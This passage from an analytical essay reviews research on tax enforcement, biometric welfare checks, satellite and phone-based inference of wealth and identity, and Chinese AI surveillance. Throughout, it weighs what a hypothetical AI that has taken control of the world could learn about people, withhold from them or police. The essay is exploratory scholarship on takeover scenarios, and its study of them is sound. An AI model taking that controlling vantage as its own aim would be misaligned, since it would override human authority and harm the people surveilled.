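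Only 10 to 20 percent of the firms filed a corrected return. Some of the emails never reached the right person, but most firms didn't comply, and legal obstacles made it hard for the authority to prosecute them. Officials knew the firms' names and roughly how much revenue was missing, but couldn't make most of them respond.

The firms that did respond raised the figure the authority could check. When the notice gave the authority's estimate of their revenue, 36 percent of them reported exactly that amount. But responding firms also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every dollar of extra revenue, and tax is due only on profit. A profitable firm told that it had failed to report $100,000 of sales would typically add $93,000 of revenue and about $89,300 of costs, leaving roughly $3,700 of extra profit. Ecuadorian firms had to give 15 percent of profits to their employees and pay 25 percent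 tax on the rest, so the government would receive about $790. Without the extra costs, it would have received nearly $20,000.

Some of these costs may have been real. Auditors looked for firms with suspiciously low profits relative to sales, so a firm that hid part of its sales had a reason to hide some costs too. But over half the discrepancies were above $50,000, and firms most often added costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which is very hard to check. Carrillo and colleagues think honest corrections are unlikely to explain most of the added costs. The authority could tell real costs from invented ones only through expensive audits.

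A dominant AI might read every invoice and make those audits cheap. This would work best on firms that keep digital accounts and trade with other firms that do. When the farmer sells beans for cash, her customers don't report the sale. Even if overhead images revealed the size of her harvest, she could say that weevils had eaten a third of it.

### Fingerprints and food in India

Unlike tax, which gives people a reason to avoid officials, welfare gives them a reason to be found. Governments that hand out money and food worry instead about leakage, the share of spending that never reaches the people entitled to it. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, compare two of their own large experiments in which people proved their identity with fingerprints.

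Andhra Pradesh introduced payment cards linked to fingerprints for pensions and for a scheme that guarantees paid work to rural households. A lottery decided which areas got the cards first, between 2010 and 2012, in eight districts with about 20 million rural people. Officials also had local agents make the payments in the villages. In areas with the cards, about 18 percent of the work scheme's money failed to reach workers, compared with 31 percent elsewhere. Government spending stayed the same, so more of the money went to workers and less to middlemen who had been overstating how much work people did. Muralidharan and colleagues found no evidence that eligible people lost out.

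In 2016, Jharkhand's state government began using fingerprint checks for subsidised food. A lottery across 132 areas determined which shops got the scanners first. At first the scanners did not reduce leakage, which remained at about 20 percent. A dealer could scan a customer's finger and then hand over less rice than she was due. People whose ration cards weren't yet linked to their identity numbers received about 10 percent less food, and customers made more wasted trips to the shop.

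In July 2017 the government began using the scanner records to decide how much grain each dealer got. A dealer who was supposed to distribute 100 kilograms a month but recorded only 70 would receive 70 the next month. The value of the grain the government sent out fell by 31 percent. About 70 percent of that fall came from reduced leakage, but the other 30 percent was food that eligible people would otherwise have received. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people with a legitimate claim lost their benefits at some point during the reforms.

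The government made this worse by charging dealers for months of grain that, according to the records, they should still have had. Many had already sold it illegally or let it spoil, so they had too little for their customers. After dealers and customers complained, the government suspended the policy and later brought it back with more frequent adjustments.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his co-authors object that this short episode doesn't change their view of the fingerprint checks as "pain without gain". That description fits the first stage well, even on the figures from Muralidharan and colleagues, but it seems too harsh for the second, when leakage fell, though eligible people bore much of the burden. The state had also been cancelling the ration cards of supposed "ghosts", people who existed only on paper. According to The Wire, a sample survey by the same three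 economists found that close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two states mainly to what their governments wanted. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service. It brought in the cards over several years, never made them compulsory, and let trusted local officials confirm a payment if a scan failed. Jharkhand wanted to save money and had scanners in over 90 percent of shops within six months, when about 23 percent of recipients still hadn't linked their identity numbers. This explanation is plausible, but the lotteries compared areas within each state, so the comparison between states isn't an experiment. The states also differed in their programmes and technology.

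### Identification without enforcement

The Indian results complicate the lesson from Liberia. Owners in Monrovia mostly ignored proof that the authority had identified them unless it came with a threat. In Jharkhand, people lost their food without anyone threatening them or going to their homes, because the dealer kept the rice when a scan failed or a number was missing from a database.

The difference is that an authority has to send someone to take a thing from people, but can withhold it without sending anyone. If it controls something people need, it can enforce its rules by refusing them at the identity check. A dominant AI that ran the food supply or the payment system could therefore punish identified people with very little effort, and could do so by mistake. The farmer grows most of her own food and sells the rest for cash, so the AI would have less to withhold from her, though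 it would have more if she came to rely on a pension.

Identification can also be enough to reduce fraud when the fraud relies on invented people. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a study of India's cooking gas subsidy, where invented customers were a large part of the fraud. When the government began to pay the subsidy only to people with a verified identity, household gas purchases fell by 11 to 14 percent, and they rose again when it abandoned the system. In Jharkhand, by contrast, dealers were cheating real customers on the quantity of rice, so someone had to weigh the rice to catch them.

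If an AI put scales in every shop, the dealers might mix in stones, as the Malaysian farmers did with their tithe. Each new check would leave fewer ways to cheat, but it's hard to say whether those ways would ever run out. Firms in Ecuador needed only one line on a form that nobody could verify to cheat.

### Authorities with too few people

None of these studies tested an authority with unlimited staff. The Ghanaian result depends on a staff shortage, because the tablets mainly helped collectors who had been spending most of their time looking for houses. In Kananga, 50 state agents and 111 chiefs worked on the campaign. The Liberian authority concentrated its enforcement on the most valuable properties and left most owners alone. Bergeron and colleagues mention a study by Basri and co-authors that compares raising tax rates with having more officials per taxpayer, but even that increase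 in staff falls far short of an official for every household.

That makes it risky to apply the results to a dominant AI. If people refuse to pay because they expect no consequences, compliance might rise steeply once a machine followed up every unpaid bill, but it might hardly rise if they have no money. The average household in Kananga had an income of about $106 a month, and nobody knows how many of those who didn't pay a $2 tax would have paid if a collector had come back every day.

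## How much human life goes unrecorded and how much machines can infer

All of those experiments started from a list, such as the property register in Monrovia. A dominant AI would also need lists, or a substitute. Nobody knows exactly how many people the existing lists leave out, and the best figures measure different things.

### People without internet, papers or a formal job

About 2 billion people are offline in 2026, according to the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026). The other 6.3 billion, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet. These figures combine national surveys with ITU's own estimates for countries that lack them. ITU also lowered its 2025 figure for people offline from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion, a revision about as large as the fall between 2025 and 2026.

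Most offline people live within range of a mobile network. About 24 percent of the world's population doesn't use the internet, but only about 3 percent lives outside the reach of at least a 3G network. Even if everyone in that 3 percent is offline, roughly seven in eight offline people could connect if they had a suitable phone and could afford the data. In low-income countries, 32 percent of people use the internet, but 57 percent of those aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Many people who never go online therefore still leave call records with a phone company.

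As of 2024, more than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* uses a survey for adults and UNICEF's birth registration rates for children. Over half of the people without identification are children whose births are unregistered. Among adults without it, 41 percent say they can't buy a SIM card, so a lack of papers can keep people out of phone company records too.

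People with official identification aren't always recorded in a database. An earlier edition of the World Bank's *Global Dataset* estimated that about 850 million people had no official identification, while at least 1.1 billion had no digital record of their identity. The difference is people whose details exist only on paper, perhaps in a ledger at a district office.

Informal work is much more common. In 2025 it accounted for 57.9 percent of employment worldwide, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO relies mainly on household and labour force surveys and uses models to estimate missing data. The share was 87.6 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 8.1 percent in Northern America and Europe, and the worldwide share has barely changed in ten years. UN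 News (2026) reports that the ILO expects about 2.1 billion people to hold informal jobs in 2026.

An informal worker isn't necessarily hard to find, though. A job can be informal simply because it lacks social protection. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* reports that over half of public sector workers in Timor-Leste and Cambodia are informal, and their governments presumably know the names of people on their own payrolls. Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026) reports 66.5 million informal domestic workers, many of whom must be well known to the household they work for but not recorded by any office. Comparisons between countries also need care, because some countries use newer definitions than others, according to Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026).

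The three groups overlap, so their sum of 4.9 billion counts some people more than once. The farmer is in all three groups, while the retired bus driver is only in the first and the language tutor only in the third. Nobody has published a world total for people in all three, but it can't be very large. Less than half of the roughly 800 million people without identification are adults, so at most about 400 million adults, or one in twenty people worldwide, lack papers as the farmer does, and some of them have phones.

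### Guessing at hidden output

Although 58 percent of workers are informal, the usual estimates of informal activity's share of output are far lower. EY's *Why the shadow economy persists and how governments are responding*, a summary of the consultancy's own study of 131 countries, puts unreported activity at 11.8 percent of world output in 2023. The simple average of the country figures is higher, at 19.3 percent, because poor countries have small economies and large informal sectors. Suppose a rich country produces 90 units and 10 percent goes unreported, while a poor one produces 10 units and 30 percent goes unreported. The average of the two rates is 20 percent, but only 12 percent of their combined output is unreported.

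Economists can't observe hidden output, so they infer it from traces it leaves. One method uses cash. People who avoid tax prefer to be paid in banknotes, so an economist estimates how much cash a country would hold if taxes were low, and treats the rest as the currency of the informal economy. If the extra cash is *E* and each note changes hands *v* times a year in purchases that count towards output, hidden output is

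*E* × *v*.

With 30 billion in extra cash, hidden output is 150 billion if *v* = 5 and 240 billion if *v* = 8. Nobody can observe how fast notes circulate among people who are hiding their business, so economists have to assume a speed, often that of the official economy. The method also misses work that people pay for in kind or by phone.

A second method treats the informal economy as a latent variable, meaning something unobserved that connects observed causes with observed effects. Economists call it MIMIC, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". In a simplified form, the size of the informal economy, *I*, depends on causes *x* such as corruption and poverty, and in turn affects indicators *y* such as the share of people in insecure work:

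*I* = γ<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + error

*y* = β*I* + error.

The model would fit the data equally well if *I* were twice as large everywhere and β half as large. The results can therefore suggest whether informality has grown, but not whether it stands at 10 or 20 percent of output. Setting the scale requires an outside estimate.

*Mapping the Informal Economy Around the World with an Enhanced MIMIC Approach* (Asllani, Dell'Anno and Schneider, 2024) applies a version of this method to 110 countries. Its model describes how each country's informal economy departs from its own average, and the level comes from other sources. For richer countries, the paper uses national statisticians' estimates. For the others, it mostly multiplies the ILO's count of informal workers by household consumption per worker. Its figures for poor countries are therefore not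 independent evidence of how much those workers produce.

The results can be erratic. Asllani and colleagues' estimate for Morocco falls from 20.9 percent of output in 2015–17 to 14.4 percent in 2018–20, then returns to 20.6 percent. Their model had only five outside values for Morocco to calibrate against, so the dip is more likely an error than a real fall. Earlier work with the same kind of model put Bolivia's average for 1991 to 2015 at 62 percent, whereas their estimates for Bolivia never go much above 42 percent.

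The sharpest critic is the economist Edgar Feige. In *Reflections on the Meaning and Measurement of Unobserved Economies*, he accuses Friedrich Schneider, the method's best-known user and one of Asllani's co-authors, of conceptual flaws, "apparent manipulation of results" and documentation too thin for anyone to replicate the work. Schneider replied that his data are properly documented and that the same criticisms apply to Feige's own estimates. Feige has abandoned one of his own methods. Outsiders can't easily judge the charge of manipulation, but the problem of scale is real, and Asllani and colleagues themselves write that any figure will be "merely an estimate at best".

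The definition also leaves out the farmer. Asllani and colleagues count only lawful market production that people deliberately conceal from the authorities. She eats much of what she grows rather than selling it, and she has never concealed the rest, because no official has ever asked her about it.

### Censuses and maps that miss people

Counting unregistered people requires knowing the total population, and in some countries even that is disputed. Papua New Guinea's 2011 census counted about 7.3 million people, and by 2022 the official estimate was a little over 9 million. That December, The Times reported that an unpublished study for the UN's population agency had put the population at about 17 million. The prime minister, James Marape, admitted he didn't know who was right.

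The country's statistical office then published an estimate of 11.8 million for 2021. It counted buildings in satellite images and multiplied the total by the average number of people per building, which it estimated from household counts, including some from a campaign to hand out mosquito nets. Errors in the two numbers compound. If the images miss a fifth of the houses because trees cover them, and the assumed household is a fifth too small, the estimate will be 64 percent of the true population (0.8 × 0.8). A 2024 census gave a preliminary figure of about 10.2 million, less than the satellite-based estimate for three years earlier. The census takers also had trouble reaching people, so the true population is still uncertain.

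Elsewhere, the national population total may be accurate even though maps of where people live are not. Planners and aid agencies often use gridded population maps, which divide the land into small squares and estimate the number of people in each. Most of these maps distribute a district's census total among its squares based on features such as roads, lights and buildings.

*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025, *Nature Communications*) checks five widely used population maps against counts of people displaced by 307 dam projects in 35 countries. These counts exist because a government that dams a river has to move, and often compensate, the people who live in the valley. The most accurate map had 53 percent too few people in the flooded areas, and the least accurate had 84 percent too few.

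A map can undercount a river valley even when its total for the district is right. People crowd into valleys because the soil is good, so a map that spreads the district's population too evenly will put too few of them in the valley and too many on the slopes. The undercount therefore doesn't imply, as some press coverage suggested, that the world might hold far more people than anyone thought. The comparison also covers 1975 to 2010, and newer maps use much better images of buildings. Dam authorities may have miscounted as well. Still, an error of one half in the best map is very large. A dominant AI that used such maps to decide how many machines or how much food to send to the farmer's valley could be badly wrong, though it could correct the mistake by sending something to look.

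### Wealth from satellites and phone records

Machines can estimate a village's wealth as well as its population. Researchers train a neural network to predict wealth from satellite images, using villages where a survey has recorded what households own. Roads, metal roofs, field shapes and lights at night are all useful clues. The network then estimates wealth in places that no surveyor has visited. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being in Africa* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020) did this for about 20,000 African villages. In countries that the network had not trained on, its estimates accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in village wealth.

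That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because towns are richer than the countryside and look very different from above. If the gap between town and country accounted for 60 percent of the variation in village wealth, a model that could only tell towns from fields would score 60 percent, but it couldn't identify the poorer of two farming villages. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, found that accuracy falls when the comparison is within rural areas alone.

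Corral, Henderson and Segovia point out in *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) that researchers usually check poverty maps made with machine learning against small surveys, which are imprecise. They instead used a very large Mexican survey as a stand-in for a census, so they knew the true poverty rate in each place. Machine learning could match older statistical methods when it had good data. But the version closest to common practice, using publicly available geographic data, did poorly against the true rates and was no better than the older methods at directing aid to poor places.

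In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud also warn that a model trained to keep its average error small tends to pull its estimates towards the middle, so the poorest villages look better off than they are. The paper proposes a correction, but an authority that used the uncorrected map to find the very poor would overlook some of them.

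The images are becoming easier to use. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, released in 2025, condenses a year of satellite and other data for each ten-metre square of land into 64 numbers. In its developers' tests, its average error was about 24 percent lower than that of the methods they compared it with. Those tests mostly concerned properties such as land cover and crop type. Such a system might well identify the farmer's maize, but that would not reveal that she sold her beans early to pay school fees.

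Phone records can help estimate a person's wealth, because people with more money tend to call more often, at different times and to different places. In *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015) surveyed 856 phone users in Rwanda and trained a model to predict their wealth from their records. For individuals, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.68, so the predictions accounted for a little under half of the variation. When the predictions were averaged by district and compared with a separate survey, the correlation was about 0.92. Individual errors largely cancel out in an average, so a ruler can know quite accurately how rich a district is and still be wrong about many of the people in it.

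Togo put this into practice during the pandemic. The government used satellite maps to choose the 100 poorest rural districts (cantons) and phone records to choose the poorest subscribers in them, then sent them money by phone. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that this scheme wrongly left out 4–21% fewer poor people than a purely geographic scheme would have, but 9–35% more than one based on a full household registry. Togo had no such registry, so the phone records were a reasonable substitute, but they didn't help people without a phone, who are often the poorest.

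*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in a later trial in Bangladesh, that a score based on household surveys identified the poor most accurately, while phone records were more cost-effective for large programmes because nobody had to visit every home. An AI with plenty of machines might not be limited by the cost of visits, and could then match the survey's accuracy. Some error would remain in all these schemes, because what a household owns or spends changes, and people who expect a payment have a reason to look poor.

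### Boats that broadcast nothing

Machines have found much activity at sea that was missing from public records. Large ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, but many fishing vessels switch theirs off or never had one. Radar satellites can detect metal hulls at night and through cloud. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) matched radar detections from 2017 to 2021 with transponder records. They concluded that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

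*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin et al., 2025) applied the same approach to waters where governments restrict fishing. It found industrial fishing vessels in about half of the protected areas studied, and about two-thirds of the vessels that radar detected there were missing from the transponder data. A missing signal doesn't prove that a boat is fishing illegally, because some protected areas allow fishing and a government may track its own fleet through a private system.

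Open water is about the easiest background for this kind of search, and a steel ship is much easier to pick out on it than a hut under trees is in a forest. The radar also becomes unreliable for vessels shorter than about 15 metres, so it misses the wooden canoes that many coastal families fish from. It records each vessel it detects as a bright spot with a position and an approximate length, so a patrol has to go there to learn who owns the boat or who is on board.

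### From a place to a name

The same gap is wider on land. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, one pixel covers roughly 30 centimetres of ground, so the farmer standing in her field would be about two pixels wide. The image could show that someone was there. A low-flying drone could photograph her face, but no file links that face to her name.

Phone data come much closer to identifying people. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of location records for 1.5 million people, in which each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. Four such points, chosen at random, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. An authority that knew where a person had been on four occasions could usually find her record and see the rest of her logged movements. She would have to carry a phone, though, and where people share one, the record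 describes a household or a group of friends.

Phone data can also be used to infer who is friends with whom. Eagle, Pentland and Lazer (2009), in *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data*, gave phones to 94 students and staff at a university. The phones logged calls, locations and which other phones were nearby. From these logs, the researchers could correctly infer 95 percent of the friendships participants reported. Friends were identifiable because they spent time together in the evenings and at weekends, away from work.

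That worked because everyone in the group lived by a similar timetable, and the researchers knew what question to ask. Two people in the farmer's village who meet every Saturday night might be friends, cousins, or a lender and a man who can't repay him. The log doesn't show which, though their conversations might. Their relationship would matter a lot to anyone who wanted to put pressure on one of them.

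### Languages with almost no text

A machine has to understand a language to use what people say in it. The world has about 7,000 languages, but a few dominate the internet, where AI models get most of their text. English makes up over two-fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers have used to train models. Hindi, which about 600 million people speak, makes up around 0.2 percent.

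Most languages have little text that researchers can use. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages by how much text and annotated data researchers could get for them. For 88 percent of the languages, which together had over a billion speakers, there was practically nothing. Text that does exist can be unusable. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) had speakers and other volunteers inspect samples from 205 web collections that software had labelled by language. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others less than half of the sentences were acceptable. For some small languages, much of the usable text is a translation of the Bible, which would teach a model little about the speakers' daily lives.

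These studies predate the current models, and developers have since turned to recorded speech, which suits languages that people seldom write. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a system that turns speech into text in more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no such system had covered before. It got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 percent of the languages. Users can extend it to a new language with a handful of recorded examples. The African Next Voices project, also from 2025, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, including conversations about farming and health.

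Efforts like these suggest that language is a temporary obstacle, since a dominant AI could easily afford to pay speakers of every living language to talk to it. But learning a language is very different from learning what its speakers know. The African recordings come to about 500 hours per language. A village of 300 people who each talk for an hour a day produces that much speech in less than two days, and almost none of it is recorded.

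Some of the knowledge that disappears may exist nowhere else. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte (2021), in *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge*, compiled about 12,500 medicinal plant uses known to speakers of 236 indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. Over 75 percent of the uses appeared in only one language. The true share is probably lower, since neighbouring groups may share uses that no botanist has recorded. But a model with no access to a particular language would still miss much of what its speakers know, and the study covers only uses that had already been recorded.

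*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can help with the next step, working out what people's actions mean to them. Its example is the Kula Ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A table of these trades would make no sense to an economist. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski could explain them because he knew how the objects reflected a man's standing. Each description of this kind used to require a human analyst, but Kommers and colleagues argue that language models can now write and process at least some of them in very large numbers.

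They propose this as a direction for research but don't test it, and they list difficulties that more text wouldn't remove: the people involved may disagree about what a custom means, and its meaning changes. Malinowski got his account by living on the islands and talking to people. If the farmer told a machine that she had promised the unploughed strip to her cousin, it could probably interpret this easily. But so far she has told only her cousin and a few neighbours, and nobody recorded the conversation.

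## What surveillance systems and digital registers achieve in practice

The Chinese government can read much of what people in its cities say to each other. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a man who joked about it to a colleague on the messaging app WeChat. The message disappeared from his phone, and his colleague never received it.

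China is probably the best case for judging what AI adds to a government that already has plenty of money, police and data. Most of the research is about city dwellers with identity cards and phones, so it is weaker evidence about villages like the farmer's.

### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues test whether facial recognition helps Chinese police prevent unrest. They searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial recognition firms and found about 28,000 by police and other security bodies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used a database, compiled from news reports, of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (for example, of a boycott) between 2014 and 2020.

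Police buy facial recognition in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A city could therefore have both a lot of facial recognition and a lot of protests even if the technology worked, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading.

Beraja and colleagues avoid this problem by using the weather. Storms and heat affect whether people gather, and police cannot control them. The researchers used an algorithm to select, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, those that best predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then test whether the same protest-favoring weather leads to fewer incidents where police have already built up more facial recognition.

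An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of weather on the number of incidents by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. If a spell of weather would normally have brought eight extra incidents, there would be about six in the first case and four or fewer in the second. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming the crowd. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference either. Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs.

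Although the weather varied by chance, the police chose where to install the AI, and departments that bought a lot of it may have improved in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and none explained the result. However, the main estimate is only about twice its margin of statistical error, so it is fairly uncertain. Police who bought facial recognition might also have got better at keeping incidents out of the news. The evidence against this is that the pattern is similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors treat differently.

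Even if we take this result at face value, the technology removed less than half of the weather's effect on protest. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded more of them as surveillance has grown. Both findings can be true, because unpaid wages and land seizures can increase protest across the country while police with better technology prevent more of it than police without. The monitor may also have become better at finding protests.

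### Informants and neighbourhood staff

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks that cameras get too much of the credit for China's surveillance. His book *The Sentinel State* draws on the yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 counties publish, in which officials sometimes disclose how many informants they have or how many people they watch. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he describes labour and organisation as the backbone of the system and gives these estimates:

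- Between 9.8 and 15.4 million people, or 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, are ordinary informants. Most are unpaid.
- Between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on the two main watch lists, which include repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities.
- There are about 2 million uniformed police.

China has few secret police for its population. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts the country's main domestic security agency at about 100,000 agents. East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers for a population about one-ninetieth the size of China's.

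All these figures are rough, because Pei had to scale up from the counties that disclosed any data. They imply about one or two ordinary informants for each person on a watch list. Around sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch a single target. Doing that for everyone on the lists would take 36 to 64 million people, at least 18 times the number of uniformed police, so the government can do it only for a small number of people or for a short time. Pei thinks protests by another 1 percent of the population could overwhelm the system.

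Cameras mostly cover public places, so somebody still has to check that a person on a watchlist is at home, which a neighbourhood official can do by knocking on the door. The Chinese Communist Party can recruit such helpers cheaply because it has influence over people's jobs, universities and housing committees. Pei concludes that a foreign government that buys Chinese equipment won't get Chinese levels of control with it. Carrozza and colleagues are more worried about exports. They accept that human networks matter in China, but think ready-made systems give governments without such networks a shortcut they previously lacked.

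A dominant AI might start out more like those foreign governments, with excellent equipment but no party members in the village. It wouldn't need many informants. Pei's ratio comes to two or three in a village of 300, and they would know why the farmer left her strip unploughed, which a camera couldn't show. But they would have to be willing to report to the AI truthfully.

In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) considers the technology more effective than Pei does. China has about 700 million cameras, or one for every two people. Police can use recent language models to search hundreds of thousands of them for, say, a person in a green hoodie. The Stasi collected more than its analysts could read, a problem that software largely removes. Images can also go straight to a command centre, so local officials have less chance to play down a riot.

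But Weber agrees that the system has needed people to do most of the physical work, though it can cancel a person's train ticket or stop an internet-connected car from starting. It also doesn't always help officials predict events. In 2024 students in Zhengzhou took up cycling 65 kilometres through the night to eat dumplings in Kaifeng. The authorities had drones and cameras and could watch the rides for weeks, but they were still surprised when tens of thousands of cyclists blocked the highway. They could find and probably identify almost anyone on that road, but they didn't understand why students were enjoying it so much or know how many friends each would bring the next weekend.

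### When people hide what they think

People who dislike the government usually have something to hide, unlike the students on the dumpling run. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that this makes AI a less effective tool of control, because it has to learn from what frightened people are willing to say. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

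When a government punishes certain remarks, people stop making them or make them indirectly. Censorship software trained on past posts therefore has few examples of what it is supposed to catch. In a crisis, when the government most needs the software, people suddenly speak openly and write things unlike anything in the training data, so the software performs worst then.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Yang scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, and the problem was worse during political crises. Training on more posts from the censored platform made hardly any difference, but accuracy improved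 significantly with training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people had discussed similar subjects without censorship.

It is unclear how much accuracy a censor would lose in practice. Yang's abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and Farrell calls one improvement "negligible" and the other significant without giving numbers. The company's model is also an imperfect benchmark, since it was presumably trained on censored posts too and may have missed some of the same things. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than that it cripples censorship.

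Earlier work supports the first part of the argument, that censorship changes what a model learns. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese-language encyclopedia, with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The software represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and events in Chinese history. According to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024), Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia about 1.3 million, so a developer who collects as much Chinese text as possible will get mostly censored material.

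Law doubts that foreign data can make up for this. People inside China refer to politics in ways that outsiders don't, so posts from Twitter are only partly useful, and human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. This is consistent with Yang's results if foreign data improve the software but don't fully fix it.

Yang had begun presenting these results by 2023, but newer AI has probably weakened the argument since then. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, documents the Communist Party's use of large language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance. A model that has been trained on a great deal of uncensored text can often explain a joke it has never seen before, so indirect wording protects people less than it did. But even a very good model has nothing to interpret when someone has never expressed a political opinion.

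This problem might be worse for a dominant AI. China's censors can learn from places they don't control, but an AI that controlled the whole world would have no uncensored country to learn from. It would have an archive of what people said before it took over, but that would gradually go out of date. However, the Chinese government censors people because it fears they could organise against it. An AI that nobody could overthrow might have no reason to punish complaints, so people might keep making them where it could hear.

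The AI would learn little about the farmer from any of this, because she just tells her neighbours what she thinks of the government. She isn't trying to hide her opinion from a censor.

### A million false alarms

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if people spoke freely, which it calls "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it flags them. If the government sets the threshold low, the system catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the government. A high threshold spares the innocent but misses opponents.

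Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate detector can flag far more innocent people than opponents. Suppose a country has 100 million people, of whom 10,000 are actively working against the government, and a detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 9,900 opponents and 999,900 innocent people (1 percent of 99,990,000), so only about one flag in a hundred is right.

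The obvious reply is to check again. If a second test is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it clears 99 percent of the innocent people and keeps 99 percent of the real opponents. About half of the remaining flags are then right. A third such test would leave about 9,700 opponents and only 100 innocent people. Alternatively, the government could raise the threshold. The table compares some of these options, with invented error rates:

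| Method | Opponents flagged | Opponents missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9,900 | 100 | 999,900 | 1% |
| One test with a higher threshold, which catches 70% of opponents and wrongly flags 0.01% of others | 7,000 | 3,000 | 9,999 | 41% |
| Two independent tests | 9,801 | 199 | 9,999 | 50% |
| Two tests, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9,801 | 199 | 499,950 | 2% |

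The last row shows why checking isn't always a solution. Suppose the first test flags a man because he often visits a house where an activist lives. If the second test uses the same location data, it will probably flag him too. Only new information will clear him, such as the fact that his mother lives upstairs. An AI might find such information in seconds for someone with a phone and a long digital history, but for the farmer, someone would have to ask in the village.

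Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human checking creates a bottleneck because alerts arrive faster than analysts can deal with them. Whether this happens depends on how often the government scans the population. If each of the 1,009,800 flags takes an officer a day to check, and officers work 200 days a year, one scan would occupy about 5,000 officers for a year. At China's ratio of police to population, a country of 100 million would have about 140,000 officers, so it could spare 5,000. Monthly scans would take about 60,000 officers, which is probably more than it could spare.

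Their claim that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" therefore seems right only if "perfect" means making no mistakes. As they write, no amount of computing power changes the arithmetic for a given error rate, but better models and cheaper checks can lower that rate. A harder problem is that the fact to be detected may not exist yet. A man's decision to join a protest may depend on his brother's, or on something that happens that morning, so even perfect records of his past wouldn't be enough to predict it.

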